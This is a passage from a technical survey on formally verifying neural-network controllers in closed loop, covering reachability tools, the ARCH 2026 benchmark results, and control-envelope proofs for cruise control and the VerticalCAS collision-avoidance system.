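The linear model has to hold wherever the state can go during one time step of the analysis, which may be outside the original cell. But finding out where the state can go requires the model. They resolve this circularity by guessing a region and checking it afterwards:

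1. Simulate trajectories from random states in the cell, draw a region around their start and end points, and enlarge it.
2. Fit a linear function to the network's outputs in this region by regression.
3. Use the largest and smallest differences found between the network and the linear function as the limits of the noise.
4. Compute the reachable set for one time step with CORA. If the set leaves the region at any moment, enlarge the region and start again.
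5. Record which cells the state can reach, and search the resulting graph as with a table of outputs.

The test case is an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and steers using a camera on its wing. Its state is the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ. A network estimates both from the camera image, and these estimates set the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. Since no formula describes all possible camera images, a second network generates 8 × 16 pixel images from the state and two variables that represent changes in the surroundings. Joining the two networks gives one with only four inputs, but a proof about it covers only generated images, not everything a real camera might record.

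They divided the state space into 16,384 cells and calculated from what share of it the aircraft provably stays on the runway:

| Controller | Share of the state space |
|---|---|
| 1 reading per second | 90% |
| 2 readings per second | 89% |
| 10 readings per second | 76% |
| 100 readings per second | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |
| Continuous, noise limits widened by 10% | 83% |

The fixed-rate analyses collapse at 100 readings per second because they use output ranges and return to whole cells after every reading. The continuous version also showed that an aircraft starting within 9 metres of the centre line and 10 degrees of its direction ends up in a small area around the centre.

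These percentages depend on noise limits that nobody has fully verified. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues used α,β-CROWN and nnenum to try to prove, for each cell, that the network stays within the limits. The tools reached no answer for about 80 percent of the cells. Most α,β-CROWN queries timed out, even when allowed 12 hours, and nnenum mostly stopped with errors. Most of the remaining queries succeeded, but a few produced counterexamples about 5 percent beyond the limits, so the researchers widened the limits by 10 percent.

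The tools accepted conditions only on outputs, but these queries compare the output with a function of the input. The workaround was to add connections that carry the inputs to the last layer. Ladner and colleagues report that VNN-LIB 2.0, a query language released in 2026, supports richer arithmetic conditions and several networks in one query. Support for several networks is also useful for comparing a network with its smaller replacement.

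ArjomandBigdeli and Bak turned part of the task into the LinearizeNN benchmark. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou and nnenum among the tools that attempted it. The 60 queries that α,β-CROWN decided in 2026 cover at most 60 of the 16,384 cells.

### Why a sampled error is not a bound

A proof needs an upper bound on the error, but the largest error in a sample can be smaller than the largest error overall. For example, three ReLU units can add a spike of height 0.5 and width 0.001 to the running controller. A set of 100 random samples from [−1, 1] misses this spike with a probability of 95 percent, yet the spike can shift the next state by 0.25.

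As with the fitted polynomials, samples can guide the choice of neuron groups or linear functions, but a verifier has to establish the margin. *DeepAbstract* (2020) merges neurons that behave alike on a dataset, which can shrink a network considerably. According to Ladner and Althoff, however, 80 to 90 percent of the neurons remain when the method has to provide formal error bounds.

### When the margin is too wide

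A sound error margin can still be too wide to verify the plant. In the cruise-control example, the margin of 1.0234 is an error in the commanded acceleration. A constant error of this size displaces a car by at most about 4.6 metres in 3 seconds. The cars start at least 83 metres apart and need a distance of about 52 metres at their initial speed, which leaves enough room for that displacement. Over 30 seconds, the bound on the displacement grows to about 460 metres unless the analysis also captures how the controller corrects the error.

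In the extreme case, M is a constant, the margin covers the controller's whole output range, and the result is a range envelope on a single cell.

*Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) adds the margin to the state instead of the output. The real controller solves an optimisation problem to find each control input, and a network replaces it during the analysis. The method computes a box of reachable states for the loop with the network, then enlarges the box by a bound on how far that loop's trajectories can deviate from those of the loop with the real controller.

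Designers can also fix the margin before they train the network. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) designs a controller that plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem and tolerates a chosen error in its control input. Any network that provably stays within that error of the controller has the same safety and stability guarantees. The margin is therefore never too wide for the plant, but training has to produce a network that meets it.

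## Propagating an envelope through the plant over time

An envelope bounds what the network can output at one reading. To prove that the plant stays safe, a tool also has to work out where those outputs can take it at every moment up to and including the next reading. If the plant moves in continuous time, this means enclosing all solutions of a differential equation.

### One control step

The running example becomes a continuous-time system if the plant is ẋ = u and the controller reads the state every 0.5 seconds. After τ seconds the state is x + τu, so at the next reading it is x + 0.5u, as before.

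Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, present DiffReach, a tool that runs on graphics processors. It handles a control step as follows:

1. Bound the network on the current set of states. In the running example, zonotopes give −x ± 0.5 on [−1, 1].
2. Hold the output. The tool adds u to the state as an extra variable with the equation u̇ = 0, which keeps it constant until the next reading.
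3. Divide the hold into short substeps and, for each one, compute a set that contains every trajectory throughout the substep. These sets form a *flowpipe*. In the running example, the state after τ seconds lies in (1 − τ)x ± 0.5τ.
4. Pass the set at the end of the hold, here 0.5x ± 0.25, to the next control step.

The safety check compares the unsafe set with the whole flowpipe, so it also covers the motion between readings.

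Few plants have such a simple solution. For the others, many tools use *Picard iteration*, which rewrites the differential equation as

x(τ) = x₀ + ∫₀^τ f(x(s)) ds.

Substituting a trial solution into the right-hand side gives a better one. For ẋ = −x with x₀ in [−1, 1] and a substep of 0.1 seconds, the constant trial solution x₀ becomes x₀(1 − τ) after one round. To bound the remaining error, the tool tries a margin, such as ±0.01, and substitutes x₀(1 − τ) ± 0.01 into the right-hand side. The result differs from x₀(1 − τ) by at most τ²/2 + 0.01τ, and this bound is 0.006 at the end of the substep.

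Since 0.006 is less than 0.01, the guessed band maps into itself, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that it contains the true solution. Further rounds shrink the margin to about 0.0056, while the true error is 0.0048. A first guess of ±0.001 would have failed because the result, ±0.0051, is wider than the guess, and the tool would then have tried a larger guess.

### Where error enters

Every stage can add states that the real loop never reaches. The network bound includes outputs that the network never produces, and the flowpipe adds a margin, which shorter substeps reduce. Passing the result of the network analysis to the plant analysis can add more such states. Shen and Chou point out that earlier tools usually connect the two analyses through intervals. In the running example, the band −x ± 0.5 becomes the interval [−1.5, 1.5] over states in [−1, 1]. Because any output in this interval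 can then be paired with any of those states, the interval allows a next state of 1.75, whereas the band allows at most 0.75.

DiffReach avoids this conversion by writing both the state and the output in the form

c + Az + I,

where the variables z mark the position in the start set, c and A are a fixed vector and matrix, and I is an interval for the remaining error. This is a Taylor model with a linear polynomial. To get the network's output into this form, DiffReach requires CROWN to use the same slope for its upper and lower bounds. Because the state and output share z, the tool can add their coefficients before it looks for the worst case.

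The same z can be used for many control steps. If the plant rotates a square by 45° at each step, the set is always exactly Az for some matrix A. It doesn't have to be enclosed in a new box at each step, so the wrapping effect does not occur.

The interval I loosens the bounds because no variable records how later outputs respond to it. After one step of the running example, the state is 0.5z ± 0.25, so its magnitude is at most 0.75. On that range the network lies in −x ± 0.375. The real controller corrects for the error of 0.25, but the output is only known to be −0.5z ± 0.625 when written in terms of z. The next state is 0.25z ± 0.5625, and the bound rises to 0.81. If the tool instead describes the whole interval [−0.75, 0.75] with a fresh variable, the bound falls to 0.56. Tools therefore rewrite their sets in new variables from time to time. This loses no precision in one dimension, but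 with several state variables a fresh box can bring back some of the wrapping effect.

Shen and Chou compared DiffReach with immrax, which propagates intervals, on a quadrotor with 128 random start sets. Immrax was slightly faster, but the sets it computed were much looser than DiffReach's, and in up to 95 percent of cases they grew until the numbers overflowed. Splitting each start set into 64 parts still left immrax's results much looser.

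### Splitting where the proof needs it

Splitting the start set tightens both the network bounds and the flowpipe. In one of Shen and Chou's tests, splitting it into eight parts reduced the volume of the reachable set from 91.9 to 27.6. The running time rose only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds, because the graphics processor handles the parts in parallel.

The gain from splitting can be much smaller. For a planar robot arm with ten joints, splitting into 512 parts narrowed the range of the hand's horizontal position from 0.84 to 0.74, while 100,000 simulated runs covered a range of 0.48. Long horizons also remain difficult. When Shen and Chou analysed a quadrotor's neural controller over five times the original horizon, 42 percent of the runs ended in infinite sets. Splitting the ranges of the three orientation angles lowered this share to 24 percent.

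An even split wastes effort on parts where the proof is easy. A tool can instead analyse the whole set, halve it if the proof fails, and continue only with the halves that fail again. If the proof is hard only in one corner, and succeeds there only on a part 1/1,024 the size of the start set, an even split needs 1,024 analyses. Repeated halving needs 21, one for the whole set and two at each of ten levels. If every region needs parts that small, though, halving saves nothing and adds the failed attempts on larger sets.

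In the yearly ARCH competition, CORA used recursive splitting on a robot that must drive around an obstacle to a goal. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA could verify the controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning only by splitting, and that this took 412 seconds. Training a second controller on sets of states instead of single states reduced the verification time to 2.3 seconds.

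### Several control steps at once

*Concrete* analysis computes a box around the reachable states after each control step and uses that box as the starting set for the next step. *Symbolic* analysis encodes several steps as one problem, with the intermediate states as unknowns, and computes a box only around the final states. When the problem covers the whole horizon, researchers also call it *one-shot* analysis. For the square that turns by 45° per step, ten concrete steps give a box 32 times as wide as the original, while one symbolic analysis of all ten steps gives the exact width.

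Symbolic analysis needs a copy of the network and the plant for every step in the problem, as in the unrolled loop. A common compromise is to split the horizon into blocks. In a driving task, Akinwande and colleagues analyse 47 control steps as four blocks of ten and one of seven. They also use concrete analysis first to limit the intermediate states, then symbolic analysis within those limits.

One-shot analysis can cover 100 steps if the controller is small and the tool uses linear bounds instead of an exact encoding. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) applies it to robots whose route comes from a large generative model, such as a diffusion model. The route is fixed before the analysis, so the loop contains only a small network that follows it. For a wheeled robot whose network had two hidden layers of eight neurons, the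 analysis took 101 seconds. For a quadcopter with 12 state variables, it took 2,153 seconds with the start set split into four parts.

For a planning network with 756 neurons, the same kind of analysis produced sets that grew without limit, while the real trajectories stayed bounded. Encoding all the time steps as one problem avoids bounding the state with a box between steps, but the error from the loose bounds on each copy of the network still accumulates.

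The benefit can also be small. Shen and Chou compared DiffReach, which worked step by step, with CROWN applied to all ten steps of a learned plant model at once. CROWN's sets were slightly tighter, but DiffReach was about 100 times faster.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, study networks that keep an internal memory between steps. They use hybrid zonotopes to store each possible start state paired with the state it leads to. The representation can be exact, but every unstable relu unit then adds a variable restricted to −1 or 1. To limit these variables, the method ranks the units by the area of the triangle that would enclose relu, then replaces some of them with that triangle, so the user can give up some accuracy to reduce computing time. The same set of pairs can be used to find both where a start state leads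 and which start states lead to a given target.

### Working from both ends

FABRIC, the strategy of Akinwande and colleagues, analyzes the system forward from the start set for most of the horizon and backward from the target for the last few steps. The proof succeeds if the forward set lies inside the backward set at the step where the two analyses meet.

In the running example, the loop halves the state at every step. Suppose the state must be in [−0.1, 0.1] after four steps. Two forward steps from [−1, 1] give [−0.25, 0.25], and two backward steps from the goal give [−0.4, 0.4]. The forward set lies inside the backward set, so every trajectory reaches the goal.

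Safety and goal-reaching need opposite kinds of approximation:

- **To prove that the loop avoids the unsafe set**, the backward set must contain every state from which the loop *may* enter it. Extra states are harmless to soundness. The forward sets must avoid the unsafe set at every step, and the last one must also avoid the backward sets.
- **To prove that the loop reaches the goal**, the backward set may contain only states from which the loop *must* reach it. Leaving some out is harmless. The last forward set must lie entirely inside the backward set.

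For the first kind of set, a mixed-integer solver finds the lowest and highest value of each state variable from which the next state can be unsafe. These values define a box. The solver uses piecewise-linear bounds on the plant's nonlinear functions, which the method must first compute over the whole operating range, where they are loose. The resulting box is smaller than that range, so the method recomputes the bounds over the box and solves again, until the box stops shrinking. Akinwande and colleagues took this *domain refinement* from earlier work on linear plants and extended it to nonlinear ones. Over five backward steps, it made the box about 3.5 times smaller for a simple car model and about 200 times smaller for a rotating rigid body.

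For the second kind of set, the best-performing variant samples states from the first box and keeps those whose next state provably lies in the target. It then fits the largest box inside the convex hull of the kept samples. A forward analysis must then confirm that every state in this box leads into the target.

Akinwande and colleagues compared FABRIC with their own forward analysis on three plants, with controllers of three sizes. The times for the largest controllers, in seconds, were:

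| Plant | Backward steps | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, safety | FABRIC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 5 of 20 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 25.6 |
| Car model | 3 of 50 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 | 793 |
| Rotating body | 2 of 10 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 | 14,841 |

A single forward run can prove both properties, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each. FABRIC proved both 3.7 times as fast as forward analysis on the car model. On the rotating body, it took twice as long to prove both but was 1.7 times as fast for safety alone. On TORA, the forward analysis was so quick that the backward steps only added work. Akinwande and colleagues chose the number of backward steps by hand and left optimising it to future work. Their plants move in discrete time, so the proofs cover the states at the control steps but not the motion between them.

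### The 2026 ARCH competition

The ARCH competition compares complete tools on continuous-time plants. In 2026, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models.

The table shows how many seconds each tool needed to complete a proof from the full start set. "Open" means the tool did not complete a proof, and a dash means the organisers list no result.

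| Benchmark | Horizon | Control steps | Width of the start set | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | 50 | 20 m and 1 m in the cars' positions, 0.2 m/s in speeds | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| TORA, relu | 20 s | 20 | 0.1 in 4 variables | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| TORA, tanh | 5 s | 10 | 0.02–0.03 in 4 variables | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| TORA, sigmoid | 5 s | 10 | 0.02–0.03 in 4 variables | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 |
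| Unicycle (car model) | 10 s | 50 | 0.01–0.05 in 4 variables | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 1 s | 20 | 0.175 and 0.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 1 s | 20 | 0.3 in 4 variables | open | 67 | 825 |
| Attitude control | 3 s | 30 | 0.01 in 6 variables | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | 50 | 0.8 in 6 variables | 33 | 3,466 | open |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 6 s | 30 | 0.2 in 2 variables | 412 | 135 | open |
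| Navigation, training on sets | 6 s | 30 | 0.2 in 2 variables | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | 40 | 36 m in position, 0.56 m/s in velocity, along 2 axes | open | – | open |
| Cart-pole | 10 s | 500 | 0.1–0.2 in 4 variables | open | open | – |

CROWN-Reach proved the most, but the ranking varies by benchmark. On the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach divided the start set into 1,024 parts and took about 100 times as long as CORA. On the first double pendulum controller, CORA found no proof, while CROWN-Reach succeeded with 225 parts and JuliaReach with 72.

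All three tools found real violations in two further tasks. In one, an aircraft leaves its permitted range within two seconds, and the other tests a second controller for the double pendulum. Because rounding errors can make a simulation wrong, CORA and JuliaReach also enclosed the violating trajectory in a reachable set.

The twelfth benchmark is VerticalCAS, the aircraft system that issues climb and descent advisories. The task is to prove safety for ten seconds, whichever permitted acceleration the pilot chooses. Tools that could not cover every choice could instead assume that the pilot always takes the middle acceleration, or always takes the one that brings the aircraft closer together. CORA and CROWN-Reach tested both rules and got the same results, each within half a second. Two of the four initial vertical speeds were safe with the middle acceleration, and only one was safe with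 the worst acceleration. JuliaReach tested only the middle acceleration and got the same results for it. The cell tables covered a pilot who varies the acceleration, within their stated limits, but a proof for one fixed rule does not.

No tool verified the docking or cart-pole task from the full start set. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of docking to its speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on the distance, and that of the cart-pole to its frequent control steps. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the analysis can add error at each of 500 steps. The cart-pole's final position and angle must also be within 0.001 of zero.

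Several tools succeeded after shrinking the start set. CORA verified the cart-pole in 227 seconds with every range cut to 40 percent of its original width, which leaves about 2.6 percent of the volume. JuliaReach verified docking with half the velocity range. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach had to cut each of the six ranges to a hundredth, leaving one trillionth of the original volume. Simulations suggest the quadrotor controller works from the full set, and CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that it does.

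The four tools had also taken part in 2025, with the same benchmarks and hardware. The tables in Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, show the same verdicts for them, so the 2026 competition produced no new proofs. The main change was speed. JuliaReach's developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries, which cut its time on the double pendulum from 2,399 to 825 seconds and on TORA with the relu controller from 232 to 66 seconds. It became slower on some tasks, including attitude control. A fifth tool, NNV, took part in 2025 but not in 2026. It verified the single pendulum in 99 seconds after splitting the start set into 1,400 parts.

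All these controllers are small, with at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons. Tools that analyse only the network can handle far larger networks, so the repeated interaction with the plant is still a major obstacle.

### Controllers that act continuously

Immrax is missing from the table because it analyses a different system, in which the controller reacts continuously instead of holding its output between updates. It was very fast on the tasks it was run on, taking 0.12 seconds for cruise control and 0.04 seconds for each of the two smooth TORA controllers. The navigation controller trained on sets took 33 seconds, with the start set split into 225 parts.

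For the single pendulum, immrax reported a violation where the other three tools proved safety. Both results can be correct. With continuous feedback, a pendulum starting at the upper corner of the start set does not reach the permitted range within the required half second. For attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as a violation in their table but describe it as a successful proof in the text.

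The running example shows why neither kind of result implies the other. With a continuous controller, the loop is ẋ = −x, and the state falls to 61 percent of its value in half a second instead of 50 percent. If the controller holds its output for 2.5 seconds, the next state is x − 2.5x = −1.5x, so the loop is unstable even though the continuous version of the same controller always converges. A proof for continuous feedback therefore applies to a digital controller only with a bound on how much the hold changes the motion.

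### The plant model and the measured state

A flowpipe encloses the solutions of the plant model's equations, but the real machine may move differently. The competition's car model includes a small disturbance, but most of its plant models are exact formulas. Nath and colleagues allow a disturbance at every step and assume its bound is known in advance. In their hardware tests, a wheeled robot stayed inside the computed sets, which supports the bound but does not prove it. If the plant model is a trained network, the guarantee applies to that network and not to the physical plant. Shen and Chou suggest enlarging the reachable sets by measured bounds on the model's error.

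The competition's controllers also read the exact state, whereas a real controller receives an estimate. Suppose the controller in the running example reads x + e, with an error e of at most 0.1. The next state is then 0.5x − 0.5e, and the bound on the state settles at 0.1 instead of falling to 0. Sensor errors of this kind made the proof by cell tables fail for the horizontal counterpart of VerticalCAS.

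Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, include state-estimation errors in the closed loop. For each true state x, they bound the controller's output over all estimates x + e within the error limits. Then, working backward from the end of the horizon, they compute a value V(x, t) for every state and time on a grid. V is the smallest safety margin that errors and disturbances can force from that point on. If it is positive, the system stays safe. The method needs no boxes around moving sets, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The solver also only approximates V, so a rigorous proof would have to bound the approximation error too.

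Lin and colleagues tested the method on a taxiing aircraft that steers by camera and must stay within 10 metres of the centre line. They used simulated test images to set limits on the errors in estimated position and heading. With limits that cover 99.68 percent of the observed errors, they verified that the aircraft stays safe for 20 seconds when it starts on the centre line. With limits that cover 99.7 percent, the same controller was no longer safe, but controllers with other steering gains were.

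About one test image in 300 therefore had an error outside the verified limits. If the aircraft took one reading per second and the errors were independent, about 6 percent of 20-second runs would include such an error. The proof does not cover those runs, although the aircraft may still stay on the runway. Real images may also produce larger errors than simulated ones.

Their second example is a rover that navigates between obstacles in the dark. The limit on its position error grows by 0.1 metres per second until it switches on its headlights, which use a lot of energy. Its neural controller imitates a planner whose outputs are stored on a grid. Lin and colleagues took about 30 minutes to bound the network's outputs on a grid of 100 million points using α,β-CROWN. The states they could not prove safe covered a larger area for the network than for the planner, partly because the network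 imitates the planner imperfectly and partly because its output bounds are loose.

For the planner, they also simulated 10,000 runs from every grid state with random errors, and these runs missed many of the unsafe states that the analysis found. They then used the analysis to calculate how long the rover can drive safely from each state without light. The resulting rule switches the headlights on before that time runs out, and slightly earlier for the neural controller than for the planner.

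## Deriving the permitted outputs from a safety proof

One can also work out which outputs are safe before looking at any network. In the running example, suppose the state has to stay in [−1, 1]. An input u takes the plant from x to x + 0.5u, which lies in [−1, 1] exactly when

−2 − 2x ≤ u ≤ 2 − 2x.

This condition is a control envelope. Every state in [−1, 1] has at least one permitted input, since u = 0 always qualifies, and every permitted input leads back into [−1, 1]. Any controller that obeys the condition therefore keeps the plant there forever.

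The network obeys the envelope if N(x) stays within these limits for every x in [−1, 1]. Checking this is an open-loop query, so a single analysis of the network covers all control steps. The network N(x) = −x obeys the envelope because the lower limit holds whenever x ≥ −2 and the upper one whenever x ≤ 2. Obeying the envelope guarantees safety but not good control. For example, the envelope also admits u = −4x, which moves the state from 1 to −1 and back forever.

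### Advisories that leave a way out

In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) used this method to test VerticalCAS, which issues climb and descend advisories. They relied on equations that Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and others had derived in 2017 to check the original table.

Suppose the aircraft climbs at speed v and the advisory demands at least speed w. If the pilot accelerates at the minimum rate a, the aircraft's height after τ seconds is

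- vτ + aτ²/2 until it reaches speed w
- wτ − (w − v)²/(2a) from then on.

An intruder below this path is safe if it never comes within the limits for a near midair collision. But this calculation applies to an advisory that never changes, and the real system can issue a new one every second. An advisory is *safeable* if the aircraft can follow it for one second and still avoid a collision with the strongest climb or descent in either the same direction or the opposite one. If the system issues a safeable advisory whenever one exists, an intruder that starts in a safeable position never causes a collision.

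For each advisory, the query covers the states in which that advisory is not safeable but another one is. If the network issues the advisory there, it makes an avoidable mistake. These regions have curved borders, but Reluplex accepts only linear conditions. Julian and colleagues divided the aircraft's vertical speeds into 100 ranges, replaced the curves with line segments that err on the unsafe side, and cut the regions into thin slices. This gave 42,032 queries, which took 11 hours on nine processor threads. Reluplex found counterexamples in 3,957 of them, or 9.4 percent. In 2,605 of these, the network advised "clear of conflict".

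Some counterexamples show serious faults, such as advising "clear of conflict" when a collision is imminent. Many others lie where the network switches between climbing and descending. The region where a climb is unsafe and the region where a descent is unsafe can meet at a single point, and the network's switching boundary must then pass exactly through that point. A trained network always misses it slightly. Using finer line segments did not help. Julian and colleagues tried five lengths, from 0.125 to 2 seconds, and found 1,476 counterexamples each time for the network they tested. They consider the requirement too strict and propose checking only states in which at least two advisories are safeable, which gives the network some room to switch.

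*Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020) describes a predictor whose design guarantees the safeable condition, which makes the check unnecessary. On this task, the predictor was as accurate as an unconstrained network.

### A control envelope for cruise control

Teuber and colleagues turned the approach into a general method, VerSAILLE (Verifiably Safe AI via Logically Linked Envelopes). Their main example is a car that follows another car driving at constant speed. Let p be the gap between the cars and v its rate of change, so v is negative while the gap is closing. The controller sets a, the rate of change of v:

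p′ = v, v′ = a.

The value of a is positive when the car brakes. In the test, a can be anything from −B to B, with B = 100 metres per second squared, which is about ten times the acceleration due to gravity and far beyond what any real car can reach. The controller acts at least once every T = 0.1 seconds.

The envelope follows from the quantity q = 2Bp − v². Its rate of change is

q′ = 2Bv − 2va = 2v(B − a),

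so full braking (a = B) keeps q constant. If q is positive, p is greater than v²/(2B), the distance needed to stop closing in. The condition q > 0 is therefore a suitable invariant: it rules out a collision, and full braking always preserves it. (Teuber and colleagues print it with ≥, which would admit states where full braking ends with a gap of exactly zero.)

Weaker braking, coasting and accelerating are permitted if they keep q positive until the next control step. Since a is at most B, q falls while the gap closes and rises while it widens. Within a step, q is therefore smallest at the start, at the end, or at the moment when the gap stops closing and begins to widen. It is positive at the start, which leaves two conditions on a:

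- At the end of the step, 2B(p + Tv + ½T²a) > (v + Ta)².
- If the gap stops closing during the step, v² < 2ap, so that it is still positive at that moment.

Suppose the gap is 10 metres and closes at 40 metres per second. Then q is 400, so the state is inside the invariant. Coasting would shrink the gap to 6 metres within one step, but stopping from that speed takes 8 metres, so the envelope excludes coasting. It permits any braking stronger than about 47 metres per second squared. If the gap were 20 metres instead, the envelope would permit every output, including full acceleration.

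The invariant is stricter than necessary in some states. If the car in front is 1 metre ahead but pulling away at 20 metres per second, q is negative and the state lies outside the invariant, even though the gap is growing. The proof does not cover trips that start there.

### Writing the proof in differential dynamic logic

*Differential dynamic logic*, or dL, is a logic for programs that mix computation with continuous motion. Its programs can assign a value (a := B), assign an arbitrary value (a := \*), and discard runs that fail a test (?Q). They can also follow a differential equation for any duration within stated limits. A semicolon joins two programs in sequence, ∪ stands for a free choice between them, and a star for any number of repetitions. With C(p, v, a) for the two conditions above, the cruise-control loop is

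ctrl: a := B ∪ (a := \*; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ B and C(p, v, a)))

plant: t := 0; (p′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T)

and the safety claim is

2Bp > v² → [(ctrl; plant)\*] p > 0.

The square brackets mean "after every possible run", so the claim covers every controller that stays within the envelope and any number of control steps, each of any length up to T. The proof is by induction. The invariant holds at the start, one round of ctrl and plant preserves it, and it implies p > 0. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, checks such proofs step by step.

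ModelPlex, a tool originally built to monitor running systems, then translates ctrl into a formula that contains no program. This *monitor formula* M(p, v, a⁺) relates the measured state to the newly chosen acceleration a⁺:

a⁺ = B, or (−B ≤ a⁺ ≤ B and C(p, v, a⁺)).

The published version treats a⁺ = 0 as a separate case. What remains is a query about the network alone:

Is there a state (p, v) with 2Bp > v² for which M(p, v, N(p, v)) is false?

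If no such state exists, the car never crashes, for the following reasons:

1. The trip starts in a state that satisfies the invariant.
2. Whenever the invariant holds at a control step, the network's output satisfies M, so ctrl could have chosen the same acceleration.
3. The dL proof shows that the invariant then holds until the next control step, where the second point applies again.

This argument does not depend on the length of the trip. To make it rigorous, Teuber and colleagues write the network itself as a dL program, which assigns an arbitrary value to a and discards every run in which that value differs from N(p, v). Each run of this program is also a run of ctrl, so the safety claim holds for it too. Their theorem also covers smooth activation functions such as tanh, but their tool, NCubeV, handles only relu networks.

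In practice the query also limits the inputs to a range on which the network was trained, here gaps up to 100 metres and relative speeds up to 200 metres per second. The theorem allows this by discarding runs that leave the range. The guarantee has no time limit, but it no longer covers a car once it falls more than 100 metres behind.

### Nonlinear conditions and linear solvers

The query contains squares and products, and it combines its conditions with nested "and" and "or". Most network verifiers accept only a polytope of inputs and a list of forbidden polytopes of outputs. Mosaic, the second part of the method, breaks the query down into problems of that kind:

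1. **Add linear bounds.** For every nonlinear condition, Mosaic computes linear conditions that are slightly stricter or slightly looser. For closing speeds up to 100, for example, p ≥ v²/200 is certain to hold if p ≥ 50, or if p ≥ 12.5 and the speed is at most 50. The original condition stays in the query.
2. **Divide the input space.** Mosaic splits the inputs into regions that don't overlap and collects all forbidden outputs for each region in one linear query. The verifier then never has to analyse the same region twice.
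3. **Run a linear verifier.** The verifier nnenum ignores the nonlinear conditions and lists every *counterexample region*, a polytope of inputs on which the on/off pattern of the relu units is fixed and some output violates the linear query.
4. **Check each region exactly.** On such a region the network is a single linear function. Mosaic substitutes this function into the original nonlinear conditions and lets Z3, a solver for general arithmetic, decide whether a real violation exists.

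The result is sound because the linear query covers every real violation, though it may also cover spurious ones. With a loosened invariant, for example, the verifier might report a violation at a gap of 7.9 metres and a closing speed of 40, but stopping from that speed takes 8 metres, so the state is outside the true invariant. The fourth step removes such cases. The procedure always ends with a correct yes or no because a network has finitely many on/off patterns and real arithmetic with polynomials is decidable. It is therefore complete for piecewise linear networks.

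The exact check is feasible because its size depends on the number of inputs, not on the size of the network. For cruise control, only p and v remain. When Teuber and colleagues gave the whole network to six general solvers, including Z3, none produced an answer, and three were still running after 12 hours.

Dividing the input space matters most for complicated queries. One of the aircraft queries below expands into as many as 39 trillion combinations of linear conditions, which Mosaic reduced to about 19,000 queries. For a cruise-control network with four layers of 64 units, the linear bounds cut the number of spurious regions from 5,658 to 1,889 and the running time from 228 to 87 seconds. Tighter bounds did not speed up the analysis of this network further. The tightest setting left 1,306 spurious regions but took 139 seconds, which Teuber and colleagues suspect is partly due to the larger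 number of queries.

That network was unsafe. It output a forbidden acceleration on about 3 percent of its inputs, and simulations from some of these states ended in crashes. Teuber and colleagues retrained it twice, starting about 13 percent of the training runs inside the counterexample regions. NCubeV then proved the new network safe in 124 seconds, except at gaps below 8 centimetres, where an emergency brake could take over.

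For comparison, they ran four closed-loop tools on 0.009 percent of the same state space. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, and the other three reached no verdict. These tools can analyse plants without a known envelope, so the comparison shows how much work an existing proof about the plant saves.

In a third example, a controller trained to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind flew 30,000 steps in simulation without a crash. NCubeV nevertheless found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space, and 72 regions with confirmed violations. The dangerous sequences of gusts were so rare that they had not occurred in training or testing.

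### Six unsafe aircraft networks

For VerticalCAS, Teuber and colleagues reused the envelope and invariant that Jeannin and others had proved in dL. Each network has six layers of 45 units, or 270 in all. The analysis covers intruders in level flight, relative altitudes up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds up to 100 feet per second, and 6 to 40 seconds until the loss of horizontal separation. It leaves out "clear of conflict", both as an output and as a previous advisory, so eight of the nine networks remain:

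| Previous advisory | Verdict | Time (hours) | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
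| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the aircraft is climbing as advised when the network tells the pilot to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. Six seconds later the two aircraft are within the collision limits. NCubeV took between 2 and 83 minutes to find the first violation in each unsafe network and spent the rest of the time listing all the others. The number of regions does not measure how dangerous a network is, because a region can be very small.

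The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact check. With linear bounds alone, the tool would have reported spurious counterexamples and no verdict.

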